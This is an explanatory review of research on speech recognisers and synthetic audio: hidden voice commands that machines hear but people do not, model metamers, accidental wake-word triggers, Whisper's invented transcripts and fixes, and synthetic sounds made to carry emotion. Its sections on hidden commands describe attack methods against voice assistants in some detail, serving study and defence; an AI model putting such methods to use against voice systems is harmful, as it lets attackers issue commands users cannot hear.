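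gpt-audio-1.5, a model from 2026, seems to use the voice more than the older models in EMIS did. With the more detailed of two prompts, adding the recording to the transcript raised its accuracy on the scripted sentences from 81.4% to 90.7%. On *Friends*, however, adding the recording lowered accuracy from 60.6% to 54.0%. The people who labelled those lines knew the whole conversation, while the model was given each line alone. In a smaller sample, adding the preceding lines raised its accuracy with the recording by about four points, but accuracy was still slightly higher with the transcript alone.

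## Synthetic and non-speech sounds that recognisers transcribe as words

A speech recogniser can output a sentence that nobody spoke for two reasons. Some sounds have nearly the same features as a spoken phrase, although people hear only noise. Hidden voice commands rely on this similarity. Other sounds resemble no phrase, but the part of the recogniser that generates text produces a likely sentence anyway. This mostly causes accidental errors, such as transcribing a jackhammer as "thank you".

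### Why noise can match a command

Older recognisers make the comparison of features explicit. CMU Sphinx, an open-source system that predates neural recognisers, describes each frame with 39 numbers: 13 MFCCs and their first and second differences. For each part of a speech sound, it stores patterns that consist of a typical value μ and a typical spread σ for each number. Leaving out constants, a frame v matches a pattern with the score

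score = −½ · Σ (v(j) − μ(j))² / σ(j)², summed over j = 1 to 39

The best possible score is 0. Real speech varies, so an ordinary spoken frame is about one standard deviation from the typical value on each number and scores around −19.5. The formula doesn't measure whether a person produced the sound, so an artificial frame closer to the typical values scores better than most real speech.

Many waveforms share the same MFCCs, so some that score well with a recogniser sound like noise to people. Listeners also rely on cues that have little or no effect on the recogniser's score, such as harmonics, smooth transitions between sounds and natural durations. A sound without these cues can score almost as well but may not seem like speech to people.

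### Degraded recordings of commands

Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, in *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), tested two kinds of hidden command. For the simpler kind, they reduced a spoken command to MFCCs and rebuilt a noisy sound from them, which removed much of what people use to understand speech. They then played the normal and degraded versions to two smartphones of the time and asked online workers in the United States to transcribe them. The table shows how often the phones and the workers got the command right.

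| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, degraded | Listeners, normal | Listeners, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Only "OK Google" worked well as a hidden command. The phones recognised its degraded version slightly more often than the normal one, but the difference was two trials out of 40, which means little. People found the degraded "Turn on airplane mode" hard to understand, but the phones also missed it more than half the time. "Call 911" failed as a hidden command because people understood the degraded version better than the phones did.

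Carlini and colleagues had expected "Call 911" to be unintelligible. They already knew the phrase, which makes it difficult to judge how a distorted version sounds to anyone else. They also suggest that Americans may recognise such a familiar phrase from very little information.

Four of the researchers judged whether each transcription meant the same as the command, without knowing which version the worker had heard. Workers could replay the sounds and earned a bonus for correct answers, so someone who heard the same sound once while doing something else would probably understand less. The phones recognised nothing from more than 3.5 metres away.

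### Sounds built from a recogniser's own model

Carlini and colleagues built the second kind of command from its phonemes, the basic speech sounds that make up its words, rather than from a recording. For each phoneme in turn, they constructed noise that scored highly against Sphinx's stored patterns. This allows far more freedom than imitating one recording, because any sequence of features that fits the phonemes will work. The phonemes could also be unnaturally short, because Sphinx was fairly insensitive to duration, which people rely on heavily.

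The speech recogniser Sphinx transcribed one such sound as "okay google, take a picture" in 82 of 100 plays. Of 377 transcriptions by online workers, only one had the right meaning, and three quarters shared no word with the command. Workers transcribed a normal spoken phrase correctly 74% of the time.

Those workers knew the recordings contained speech. In a further test, Carlini and colleagues put a hidden command between two phrases spoken by a person. Only 24% of the workers tried to transcribe the middle part, so most apparently didn't think it was speech.

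This is the clearest published case of a sound that a machine recognised as a command and people heard as noise, but the conditions strongly favoured the attack. Sphinx is now obsolete, and the researchers knew every detail of its model. The loudspeaker was half a metre from the microphone in a room with almost no background noise. The sound took 32 hours to compute and was tuned to that particular loudspeaker. All 100 plays used the same file, so 82% measures how reliably one successful example worked, not how often an attempt to make one would succeed.

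### Commands that work on several recognisers

A sound fitted to Sphinx's patterns would not necessarily work on another system. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) focused instead on the similar signal processing with which nearly all recognisers began. A distortion that changes only what this processing discards, such as phase, should make little difference to any of them.

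Abdullah and colleagues tested ten speech recognisers without using any knowledge of the models. For each recogniser and each test phrase, they found at least one badly distorted recording that it still transcribed correctly. They produced about 20,000 such recordings. Two systems that identify people by voice also continued to recognise the original speaker. However, the researchers could try many distortions and keep the ones that worked, so success against every system is a much weaker claim than a high success rate.

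They also didn't run a listening test, because they argued from research on hearing that people would find the sounds unintelligible and considered a small study redundant. Skipping the test turned out to be a mistake. In *KenKu*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) played listeners commands made by the 2019 method, by the simpler 2016 method and by their own, which looks for noise-like sounds whose MFCCs stay close to those of a spoken command. They also tested all three methods on phone and home voice assistants.

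| Method | Assistants, 10 cm away | Assistants, 1 m away | Listeners, first hearing | Listeners, by second hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 100% | 30.0% | 59.8% | 80.4% |
| Abdullah and colleagues | 63.3% | 20.0% | 46.4% | 71.0% |
| KenKu | 100% | 26.7% | 46.0% | 69.8% |

By the second hearing, about 70% or more of the listeners understood the commands from every method. As in 2016, they knew they were listening for distorted speech. Fewer people might therefore notice the words at home, but the commands are still not well hidden.

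Distance mattered more than the choice of method. All three methods succeeded every time when Wu and colleagues sent the audio files directly to five commercial transcription services, but none worked more than 30% of the time from a metre away. The methods differed little at that distance. The percentages are consistent with a test of ten commands on three assistants, in which case 30.0% and 26.7% differ by one command.

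There also seems to be a trade-off between working at a distance and being hard for people to understand. The 2016 method worked best at a metre and was the easiest to understand, which makes sense if both depend on how much of the original speech survives.

Wu and colleagues had more success at hiding commands from people by adding an adversarial perturbation to a song. Only 3.2% of listeners could identify the command after hearing the song twice. However, just 44% thought the altered songs sounded normal, compared with 83.2% for the originals. The transcription services recognised all the commands in audio files. The assistants recognised 60% from 10 centimetres away and 16.7% from a metre.

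It is unclear how well this applies to recognisers in late 2026. Many now use log-mel spectrograms, so fewer sounds share the same input values than with MFCCs, but the network that follows discards much more information. Training on noisy and distorted speech may make a recogniser less sensitive to strange artefacts, but it may also make it better at transcribing badly degraded commands.

*Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (2026) found that two common types of recogniser network process speech differently even when they are about equally accurate. A sound fitted to one network's internal activity may therefore fail on another. Matching the features both networks start from gives a sound a better chance of working on both.

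### Model metamers

Neural networks learn their own features, so researchers have to look inside them to find out which sounds they treat as equivalent. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this with model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Model metamers are artificial sounds or images that produce almost the same activity at some stage of a network as a natural sound or image does.

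A network processes its input in stages. If f_k(x) is the activity that sound x produces at stage k, then a metamer y satisfies

f_k(y) ≈ f_k(x)

Each later stage receives only the previous stage's output, so it can't recover a difference that stage k has removed. The rest of the network therefore responds identically to x and y and gives them the same label, though the stages before k may respond to them quite differently.

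One study tested two networks that identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip. It created sounds called metamers by adjusting random noise until it produced the same activity at a chosen stage of a network as a spoken word did. Twenty people then listened to the metamers and picked the word they heard from a list of 793. They could recognise metamers matched at early stages, which sounded close to the original recordings. Recognition fell sharply for later stages, where the metamers sounded like noise, even though the networks still labelled them as the original words.

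The sounds were made only to match the network's activity, not to be unintelligible. They came out as noise because the late stages had discarded much of what people need to recognise a word. This is stronger evidence of a basic difference between networks and people than a hidden command is, because the maker of a hidden command deliberately looks for a sound that people can't understand.

Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too. Those they recognised best were generally also the ones people recognised best. Much of what each network ignores therefore seems specific to that network. Later work on images supports this. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) matched images to several networks at once and obtained some that people could recognise, even when the match was made at late stages of the networks. If the same is true of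 sound, a command that several different networks recognise should be harder to hide from people.

Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on correctly labelled perturbed examples, made the metamers easier for people to recognise. It helped more when the perturbations altered a spectrogram-like stage inside the network than when they altered the waveform. But many late-stage metamers remained unrecognisable, and the adversarially trained sound networks that best resisted perturbations didn't clearly have the most recognisable metamers.

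An adversarial perturbation changes the network's answer while people still hear the same word. A metamer causes the opposite failure, in which the network's answer stays the same but people no longer hear the word. Training a network to recognise a word in more of the sounds where people hear it therefore doesn't necessarily teach it to reject sounds where they don't.

Feather and colleagues used research networks with a fixed vocabulary, not complete recognisers that transcribe sentences, and they needed full access to each network's activity. Their results show what learned features can ignore, but they don't measure how easily someone could send a command to a product.

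### Phrases mistaken for wake words

Resemblance also causes errors that nobody intended. Besides the "cereal" that can wake Apple's assistant, *GraphemeAug* (2025) mentions "Okay, poodle" for "Okay, Google" and "All exhausted" for "Alexa". Unlike with hidden commands, people can hear that these are different words, but the small wake word detector accepts a phrase that is close enough.

For *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), Schönherr, Golla and colleagues played television programmes, news and other recordings to 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers and found hundreds of accidental triggers. They also generated phrases from a pronouncing dictionary, using a measure of how many speech sounds would have to change to turn a phrase into the wake word. The measure predicted false triggers better when it counted a change between similar sounds as smaller. The researchers found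 false triggers for every smart speaker they tested.

A wake word detector has to accept some variation, because people have different accents and speak from across the room. The lower its threshold, the more false wake words it accepts. On a first-generation Amazon Echo with 2019 software, the threshold was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. It dropped to 0.43 while the device was playing music or in a call, presumably because the device's own sound made the wake word harder to detect.

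Engineers compare detectors by fixing one kind of error and measuring the other. *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025) allows one false alarm per ten hours of sound. When noise had ten times the power of the speech, a detector using the unprocessed microphone signal missed 26.7% of wake words, while one with noise cancellation missed 0.1%. A cleaner signal can therefore reduce missed wake words without causing more false alarms. *GraphemeAug* instead changed the training data. It altered the spelling of a wake word in many ways, synthesised the results as speech and trained a detector to reject them. The detector then made fewer mistakes on natural phrases that resembled the wake word, and still recognised the wake word itself.

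Most large manufacturers add a second check on a remote server. This limits the consequences of a false trigger but can't prevent them entirely, because the device has to upload audio for the server to check. Schönherr and colleagues found that an Echo uploaded at least one or two seconds of sound before the server stopped it. If the server also accepted the false trigger, the device could upload ten seconds or more of private conversation.

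### Text from sounds without speech

A speech recogniser may receive sound that contains no speech once a device is awake, or when someone transcribes a long recording. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (January 2025), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues gave 301,317 such files to OpenAI's Whisper large-v3. Most were everyday sounds from public collections, from which they had removed everything tagged as speech, singing or music. They added about 9,300 files of silence and artificial noise.

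Whisper produced text for 40.3% of the files. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Others included "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit from a volunteer subtitling site. These phrases are typical of online videos, whose subtitles were probably part of Whisper's training data.

Resemblance can't explain why so many different sounds produce the same few phrases. Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the text, works one piece of a word at a time. For features X and words w₁ to w_n, it uses

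P(w₁, …, w_n | X) = Π P(w_i | w₁, …, w_(i−1), X), multiplied over i = 1 to n

The probability of each possible next word depends on the sound and the text so far. In clear speech, the sound largely determines the next word. If the sound contains no evidence for any word, the probabilities depend mainly on what was common in training, so after "thanks for" the most likely next word may well be "watching".

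The decoder can also indicate that there was no speech by giving a high probability to a special marker. But the same network produces both this probability and the text, so both can be wrong at once.

Barański and colleagues separated the effects of the sound from the decoder's biases by cutting or repeating 200 sounds to different lengths. The last column covers only cases where Whisper produced text.

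| Length | Produced text | Same text as for the original file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 25.3% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 30.8% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 28.1% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 17.8% |

The text usually changed with the length of the recording. This suggests that the sounds didn't simply resemble certain words, because a longer recording of a dripping tap, for example, should then contain the same words. The exact rates are less reliable than this pattern, since 200 sounds is a small sample. In a separate test on 8,272 ten-second clips, between 31% and 49% produced text, depending on the type of sound, far more than the 11.6% in the table.

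Silence is even better evidence, because it resembles no word. When the researchers added silence before speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly, after it or both, Whisper repeated itself or inserted a stock phrase in 17.1% of cases, compared with 21.1% when they added other non-speech sounds.

The sound sometimes influences the text. "Meow" made up 0.48% of the outputs, or nearly 600 cases, and animal sounds often produced words such as "woof". Other outputs seem to reflect what the sound means more than how it sounds. Whisper transcribed a dog's bark as "dog, dog, dog" and a car horn as "the train is coming up". It may have learned such links from subtitles that describe sounds as well as speech.

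### Made-up text in other systems and in real speech

Other recognisers also produce text that matches nothing in the sound. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models on recordings of companies' earnings calls. Annotators listened to 3,611 clips and marked any such text, which appeared in 21.4% to 43.8% of the transcripts, depending on the recogniser. These rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed.

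The same 13 words and phrases, including "you", "okay" and "thank you", appeared in the made-up text of all seven recognisers. Nvidia's Parakeet uses a different kind of decoder from Whisper's, but stock phrases were even more common in its made-up text. Its ten most common phrases accounted for 83% of that text. The problem is therefore not limited to one design or one company's training data.

A made-up "thank you" is unlikely to cause harm in a voice command system, but longer inventions can change the meaning of a record. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) cites research in which about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained made-up content, and around 38% of those were potentially harmful or misleading. The 1% rate is a better guide to normal use than the rates for difficult clips or sounds without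 speech.

Audio language models can have the same problem. *HalluAudio* (2026) shows how 11 models answered the question "What does the speaker say in the recording?" for a clip without intelligible speech. Six of them quoted words that nobody had said, including "Thank you for watching!" and "and subscribe for more videos!" Another answer, "Kids are talking by the door", is one of the two sentences that actors repeat in RAVDESS, a popular dataset of emotional speech, so the model had probably learned it in training. This is only one clip, and the question wrongly implies that there is a speaker, so a more neutral question might produce fewer invented quotes.

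### Reducing made-up text and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to remove non-speech sound before it reaches the recogniser. Barański and colleagues tested this on speech with other sounds added before or after it. Whisper made up so much text that its word error rate was 104.8%. Silero, a neural speech detector, reduced this to 8.0%. Deleting repeated text and common made-up phrases from the transcript reduced it to 17.1%, and combining both methods reduced it to 6.5%. But a list of phrases can't catch made-up phrases that aren't on it, and it can't safely include "thank you", because people also say it.

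In September 2026, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala published a correction that works inside Whisper's decoder without retraining it. They compared the decoder's activity for non-speech sounds that led to made-up text with its activity for those that Whisper correctly left blank. This gave them a few directions along which the two groups differed most. The correction removes the part of the activity that lies along these directions. For a single direction b of length 1, it replaces the activity h with

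h′ = h − α · (h · b) · b

If α is 1, the correction removes the part of h that lies along b. In two dimensions, if h = (3, 4) and b = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The real activity has hundreds of dimensions or more, so removing a few directions leaves most of it unchanged. The correction makes Whisper assign a higher probability to "no speech", so it discards more made-up text.

The correction cut the average rate of made-up text from 31.3% to 2.4% across three sizes of Whisper and three collections of sounds when it was applied to every input, but it also made Whisper reject more real speech. The gated version first runs Whisper normally and applies the correction only if Whisper already gives some probability to "no speech". It reduced the average to 3.7%.

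(The starting average may be slightly off. The small and large models have exactly the same initial rate, 21.35%, on one collection, which looks like a copying error.)

The next table shows what the gated version cost on LibriSpeech, which has one set of clear audiobook recordings and another of harder ones.

| Whisper model | Word error rate, clear | Word error rate, harder | Speech rejected, clear | Speech rejected, harder |
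|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4.04% → 4.37% | 8.38% → 9.13% | 0.41% | 2.58% |
| Medium | 3.66% → 5.47% | 7.29% → 11.68% | 4.07% | 9.97% |
| Large-v3 | 4.06% → 6.17% | 5.87% → 6.57% | 2.86% | 1.40% |

The small model lost little accuracy, but the medium one rejected almost a tenth of the harder recordings. Even those were audiobooks, which are fairly easy to transcribe. Whisper might be more likely to classify a whispered request or a voice from the next room as non-speech, and the experiment doesn't show how often the correction would reject those. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping uncertain passages for review instead of deleting them. That would work for a medical transcript but would be less useful for a command to turn on a light, because the user is waiting for a response.

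A separate speech detector looks like the better choice for the large model. WhisperX, which finds the speech before passing it to Whisper, reduced made-up text to 5.24%. The gated correction reduced it further, to 4.09%, but WhisperX rejected none of the LibriSpeech recordings and had word error rates of 2.67% and 4.74%. These rates are lower than the original Whisper's, so other parts of WhisperX may also have helped. The correction's main advantage is that it needs no second model.

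*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) also changes Whisper's internal activity and finds a similar conflict between reducing made-up text and transcribing real speech accurately.

Neither a speech detector nor the gated correction is likely to stop hidden voice commands. The correction applies only when Whisper rates the audio as likely to contain no speech, but hidden commands have features that resemble those of speech. When Abdullah and colleagues ran a standard speech detector on 36 of their distorted commands, it detected speech in all of them.

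## Synthetic sounds that carry a chosen emotional profile

A synthetic sound can have the pitch, pace and loudness of an excited voice without anyone being excited. Methods of making such sounds depend on human speech to different degrees. A sequence of tones contains no voice. A rule-based voice contains no recordings, but its rules come from measurements of people speaking. A neural synthesiser has learned from many hours of human speech and often imitates the emotion in a particular clip. People may hear anger in tones without thinking that a person is angry, so evidence about tones can't show whether a synthetic voice would deceive anyone.

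### Emotion in eight tones

Scherer and Oshinsky (1977), in *Cue Utilization in Emotion Attribution from Auditory Stimuli*, used a Moog synthesiser to make 188 sequences of tones, without words or voice. Of these, 128 covered every combination of two settings for seven properties. The properties were tempo, pitch level, amount of pitch variation, direction of the pitch contour, loudness variation, sharpness of onset, and the number of harmonics a filter let through (three or eight). The pitches stayed roughly within the range of a human voice.

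Forty-eight students, in four groups, each rated 55 sequences. They scored how pleasant, active and strong each sequence sounded, and said whether it could express each of seven emotions. They agreed most about activity, the scale closest to arousal.

Tempo explained 31% of the variation in the average ratings, and the number of harmonics explained 14%. Pitch level, pitch variation, contour and onsets explained 3 to 5% each, and variation in loudness less than 1%. Together, the settings and their combinations explained from 54% of the variation in ratings of fear to 86% in ratings of activity. The results agreed with those of Scherer's earlier experiment in *Acoustic concomitants of emotional dimensions*, which tested fewer properties.

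Most of the effects simply added up. Keeping only the four strongest single properties for each emotion, the ratings follow

happiness ≈ 0.61 · tempo + 0.36 · pitch variation + 0.28 · onset − 0.21 · harmonics

anger ≈ 0.54 · harmonics + 0.27 · tempo + 0.26 · pitch level − 0.23 · pitch variation

In the formulas, a fast tempo, large pitch variation, sharp onsets, many harmonics and a high pitch level each count as +1, and their opposites count as −1. The results are in standard deviations from the average rating. For a fast, high sequence with sharp onsets, large pitch variation and few harmonics, the formulas give 1.46 for happiness and −0.24 for anger. With small pitch variation and many harmonics, they give 0.32 for happiness and 1.30 for anger. Changing only these two properties makes the sequence sound angry instead of happy.

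These percentages are group averages, so they hide disagreements between listeners and don't show how often one person would name a particular emotion. Asking whether a sound *could* express anger is also a lenient test. Scherer and Oshinsky varied how much the loudness fluctuated but not the overall volume, so the tiny effect of loudness in their results doesn't show what playing the tones louder would do.

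In a small follow-up, 10 second-graders, 9 sixth-graders and 10 adults chose labels for 12 sequences that had each consistently received a particular label in earlier testing. Older groups made fewer errors, and anger was the hardest emotion to identify at every age.

### The cues that voices and music share

*Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance*, a 2003 review by Juslin and Laukka, compared 104 studies of emotion in the voice with 41 studies of music performance. It converted each study's accuracy to a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, however many choices the listeners had. Listeners averaged 0.90 for voices from their own culture, 0.84 for voices from other cultures and 0.88 for music. With five emotions to choose from, scores at this level correspond to about 70% correct answers. Putkinen et al. (2025) cite meta-analyses that reach a similar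 figure for music. But people performed this music to convey an emotion, and some of them sang, so these scores may overestimate how well listeners recognize emotion in machine-made tones.

The acoustic profiles of the emotions were similar in voices and music:

| Cue | Anger | Happiness | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate or tempo | Fast | Fast | Fast | Slow |
| Loudness | High | Medium to high | Low, except in panic | Low |
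| High-frequency energy | Much | Medium | Little | Little |
| Pitch level | High | High | High | Low |
| Pitch variation | Much | Much | Little | Little |
| Onsets | Fast | Fast | – | Slow |

Angry and happy sounds differ mainly in how much high-frequency energy they have. Juslin and Laukka thought small irregularities in pitch, loudness and timing might also indicate negative emotions, but few studies had measured them.

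The tone experiment's results differ from this table for fear and anger. Scherer and Oshinsky's listeners heard fear in tones with many harmonics, while the table lists little high-frequency energy for fear. Eight of the voice studies, counting the tone experiment, found much high-frequency energy in fear and six found little, perhaps because some studied panic and others mild fear. Listeners in the tone experiment also heard anger in tones with *little* pitch variation. Of the 35 voice studies that Juslin and Laukka list for this cue, 27 found much variation in anger and only four found little, one of which was the tone experiment. Perhaps tones that move widely in pitch sound like a cheerful tune, whereas the same movement in a voice sounds agitated. Whatever the reason, copying the average angry voice may not be the best way to make tones sound angry.

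People can recognise an emotion from an incomplete profile because the cues overlap. For instance, pushing more air through the vocal folds raises both loudness and pitch, so each gives some information about the other. Juslin and Laukka argue that no single cue is necessary or sufficient, and that a musician whose instrument can't change its timbre can compensate by playing louder. This redundancy limits precision, so performers can convey broad emotions such as anger but can't reliably convey the differences between kinds of anger.

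Juslin and Laukka suggest that people hear emotion in instruments because parts of the brain that process emotional voices respond to fast, loud, harsh sounds from any source, and treat an instrument as a "superexpressive" voice. They call this idea speculative. People might instead learn from music to associate certain sounds with emotions. The improvement with age in the tone experiment fits that explanation, but children also get better at recognising emotion in voices as they grow up.

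### Models trained on one kind of sound and tested on another

*On the Acoustics of Emotion in Audio* (Weninger, Eyben and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a model could make the same transfer. The study used 154 clips of acted speech, 947 utterances from a German talk show, 2,648 pop songs and 390 other sounds, such as those of animals, tools and vehicles. Listeners had rated the arousal and valence of each recording. Weninger and colleagues trained a model on one dataset at a time and measured the correlation between its predictions and the ratings in every dataset.

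The table averages their results, counting acted and spontaneous speech as different kinds of sound.

| Features | Arousal, same kind | Arousal, different kind | Valence, same kind | Valence, different kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,373 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| Best 200 for each pair of kinds | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

Models using all the features predicted arousal moderately well on a kind of sound they weren't trained on, but could not predict valence. The results in the second row look much better, but Weninger and colleagues chose those 200 features using emotion ratings from both kinds of sound, including the kind they tested on. The first row is therefore a better guide to how a model performs on an unfamiliar kind of sound.

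Arousal predictions also transferred better from everyday sounds to speech than from speech to everyday sounds. A model trained on the 390 everyday sounds predicted arousal in talk-show speech with a correlation of 0.70. When tested on the everyday sounds, a model trained on the talk show reached only 0.38, and one trained on acted speech reached 0.20. Someone who plays artificial sounds to an ordinary emotion recogniser relies on the weaker transfer from speech to other sounds, because such systems are trained on speech. For valence, the two speech-trained models' predictions had correlations of 0.11 and −0.06 with listeners' ratings of the everyday sounds.

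Loudness was the most useful cue across speech, everyday sounds and music. Its average value correlated with arousal at 0.73 in speech, 0.57 in everyday sounds and 0.18 in music, while pitch correlated with arousal at 0.55, 0.17 and 0.09. Listeners rated loud voices and loud everyday sounds as lower in valence, or less pleasant, but loud songs as more pleasant. The result for songs may be peculiar to pop music, since the songs with high arousal also tended to have high valence.

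None of these results comes from a clean test of sounds without a voice, because most pop songs contain singing and "people" was one of the eight categories of everyday sounds. Weninger and colleagues also normalised each feature over a whole dataset, which a system can't do when it receives a single new sound.

### Voices built by rule

A rule-based synthesiser uses numerical settings to simulate the buzz of the vocal folds and the resonances of the vocal tract. It adds an emotion by changing the settings of a neutral voice.

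Juslin and Laukka's survey suggests what the rules for anger and sadness should do:

| Setting | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Higher, with more movement | Lower, with less movement |
| Rate | Faster, with fewer pauses | Slower, with more pauses |
| Loudness | Higher | Lower |
| Air pulses from the vocal folds | Steep, which adds high-frequency energy | Rounded, which removes it |
| Articulation | Precise | Slack |
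| First formant | Higher | Lower |

The evidence for the last row is limited. Six studies found a higher first formant in anger. For sadness, five studies found a lower first formant and one found a higher one.

Researchers have built synthetic voices that express chosen emotions since about 1990. Janet Cahn's 1990 study tested six emotions with 28 listeners, using rules that changed rate, pauses, pitch, articulation, the spectrum and the air pulses. In 1995 Murray and Arnott also changed the pitch contour, again for six emotions, and tested 35 listeners. In 2001 Burkhardt tried finer distinctions, such as cold versus hot anger and crying despair versus quiet sorrow, with 72 listeners. In a narrower study in 2000, Gobl and Ní Chasaide changed voice quality, formants and intensity but not pitch level or rate, which helps show what voice quality contributes by itself, although they had only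 eight listeners.

Juslin and Laukka describe these experiments but don't report separately how often listeners recognised the intended emotion in rule-built voices. The 0.90 figure for human voices shouldn't be used instead. Any such rate would also need to be compared with guessing, which gives 17% with six choices, and with results for a human speaker saying the same sentences, because people don't recognise every emotion in real voices either.

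In a real angry voice, pitch, loudness and high-frequency energy usually rise together, so measuring a recording can't show which of them listeners use. A rule-based synthesiser can change one and keep the others the same. Juslin and Laukka recommend synthetic sounds for this reason, to test whether a cue affects listeners' judgements.

### A high-arousal profile with and without a voice

Suppose an excited speaker has an average pitch of 220 Hz, varies in pitch over an octave, speaks six syllables a second and starts each one abruptly. A synthesiser can match this by playing six tones a second, spreading their pitches over the same octave and giving each a sharp onset. A pitch tracker and a loudness measure would return nearly the same averages for both sounds.

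Tones can also imitate some of the spectral effect of vocal effort. In a sawtooth wave, the kind that Scherer and Oshinsky used, the n-th harmonic has 1/n² of the energy of the first. At 220 Hz, the first four harmonics lie below 1,000 Hz and the next four between 1,000 and 1,760 Hz. If a filter passes exactly eight, the energy in the two regions has the ratio

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16) / (1/25 + 1/36 + 1/49 + 1/64) ≈ 13.7

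The difference is about 11 decibels, close to the shout's 10 decibels in the earlier spectral tilt example. With only three harmonics, the tone has no energy above 1,000 Hz, so it does not resemble any voice on this measure.

A plain tone sequence can't match the formants of speech, which move as the mouth forms each sound, because a fixed filter leaves the tones' spectral envelope almost still. Formant software may still return a number for the tones, because it measures spectral peaks whether or not a vocal tract produced them. The tones also lack breathiness, hoarseness and the slight irregularity of vocal fold vibration. Their jitter is almost zero, which is unusual for a person, especially an excited one.

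Adding moving resonances and irregular pulses would bring the tones closer to the profile, but it would also turn them into a voice synthesized from rules. A sound becomes harder to classify as non-speech as it matches more of the profile.

### Copying emotion from a clip

Some neural synthesisers speak a text in the style of a reference clip. Others follow a written description, such as "tired and disappointed". A description leaves the model to choose the pitch movements and pauses, so two systems can follow the same description and produce quite different voices.

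Emotional voice conversion starts from an existing recording and changes its emotion while keeping the words and the speaker. The 2026 thesis *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* describes a system that does this without a transcript. It works in several steps:

1. A network turns the source recording into tokens, short codes that mostly represent its speech sounds.
2. A second network summarises the speaker's voice. Its training penalises it for keeping information about the emotion.
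3. A third summarises the emotion in the reference clip, with a similar penalty for keeping information about who is speaking.
4. The system predicts a new duration for each token and a new pitch contour for the sentence.
5. A neural vocoder generates the sound from the tokens, the two summaries and the contour.

The system predicts how this speaker might say this sentence in the reference clip's emotion, whereas the pitch-editing methods described earlier apply whatever contour the user supplies. Copying the clip's contour directly would fail because its rises and falls belong to different words. Training the system doesn't require recordings of the same sentence in two emotions, so it can use ordinary emotional speech.

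The thesis reports that its listening tests and automatic measures show effective transfer that preserves the speaker and the words. Some of this evidence comes from similarity ratings, which are weaker than asking people to name the emotion, because a converted clip can resemble an angry reference more than another system's output does and still sound only annoyed.

The EMIS dataset gives a more direct measure of how well speech synthesized from reference clips conveys emotion. For each emotion, Corrêa and colleagues joined one speaker's seven longest utterances into about 30 seconds of reference speech. In the listening test described earlier, people were least accurate on clips from StyleTTS2 (39.4%) and most accurate on those from F5-TTS (62.0%). Their margin over guessing with F5-TTS was about four fifths of their margin with real recordings, and with StyleTTS2 it was less than a third.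 In most of the dataset, the words contradicted the emotion in the voice, which may have lowered the scores for synthetic speech.

### The problem with letting a recogniser keep score

Listening tests are slow and expensive, so researchers often run synthetic clips through an emotion recogniser and count how many receive the intended label. This test can be circular if the synthesiser and the recogniser were trained on recordings of the same actors, because both may have picked up those actors' habits. A high score then shows that the clips match the recogniser's model of how those actors performed anger, but other people may not hear the clips as angry.

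EMIS has this weakness because the recogniser used to check its clips was trained on the same collection that supplied the reference clips. Averaged over all the clips, the recogniser matched the intended emotion in about 51% of those from CosyVoice2, 49% from StyleTTS2 and 48% from F5-TTS. F5-TTS therefore ranked last, although listeners ranked it first. The recogniser's scores also differed by only about 3 points, while listeners' scores differed by nearly 23. The listeners judged only a balanced subset of the clips, but that is unlikely to explain such a large disagreement.

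The problem gets worse if developers use a recogniser's score to train the synthesiser, where the score is the probability that the recogniser assigns to the intended emotion. Training can raise this score by making the voice more expressive, or by adding some detail that people barely notice but the recogniser happens to associate with that emotion.

Synthetic speech can also be used to train the recogniser. The thesis on emotional speech adds its converted clips to the training data and reports that they improve emotion recognition where real examples are scarce. This is a sensible use, but the improved recogniser would be unreliable for evaluating the same conversion system, because it was trained to treat that system's output as correct.

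Human acting has a milder version of the same problem. Scherer and Oshinsky pointed out that the measured profiles of emotional voices come mostly from acted speech. Actors may copy what listeners expect anger to sound like, which would make the profiles match listeners' judgements more closely than they do in ordinary life. A synthesiser trained on actors' voices would then reproduce those expectations.

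A recogniser trained on different speakers, languages and recording conditions is a better check of whether synthetic sounds carry the intended emotion. Researchers should also test it on real recordings of the same emotions, because a 50% score for synthetic clips is close to the result for real speech if real speech scores 55%, but far below it if real speech scores 95%. Listeners still have to check at least some of the clips.

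### Is a matching profile enough?

A classifier that receives only the 88 eGeMAPS parameters must give the same label to two sounds with the same parameters, so a synthetic sound that matches an angry voice on all 88 will get the same label. A sequence of tones with the same average pitch and rate as an angry voice would probably still differ from it in formants, jitter and many other parameters.

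The argument doesn't extend to networks that learn their own features. Such a network may respond to formant movements, words or details with no simple name, and a sound that matches the 88 parameters can differ in all of these. Weninger and colleagues' results for speech-trained models suggest that a non-speech sound might shift a prediction of arousal but would control valence poorly. However, those models are from 2013 and used hand-made features. None of the tone-sequence studies tested their sounds on a current emotion recogniser, so it is unknown whether one would label as angry the tones that people call angry.

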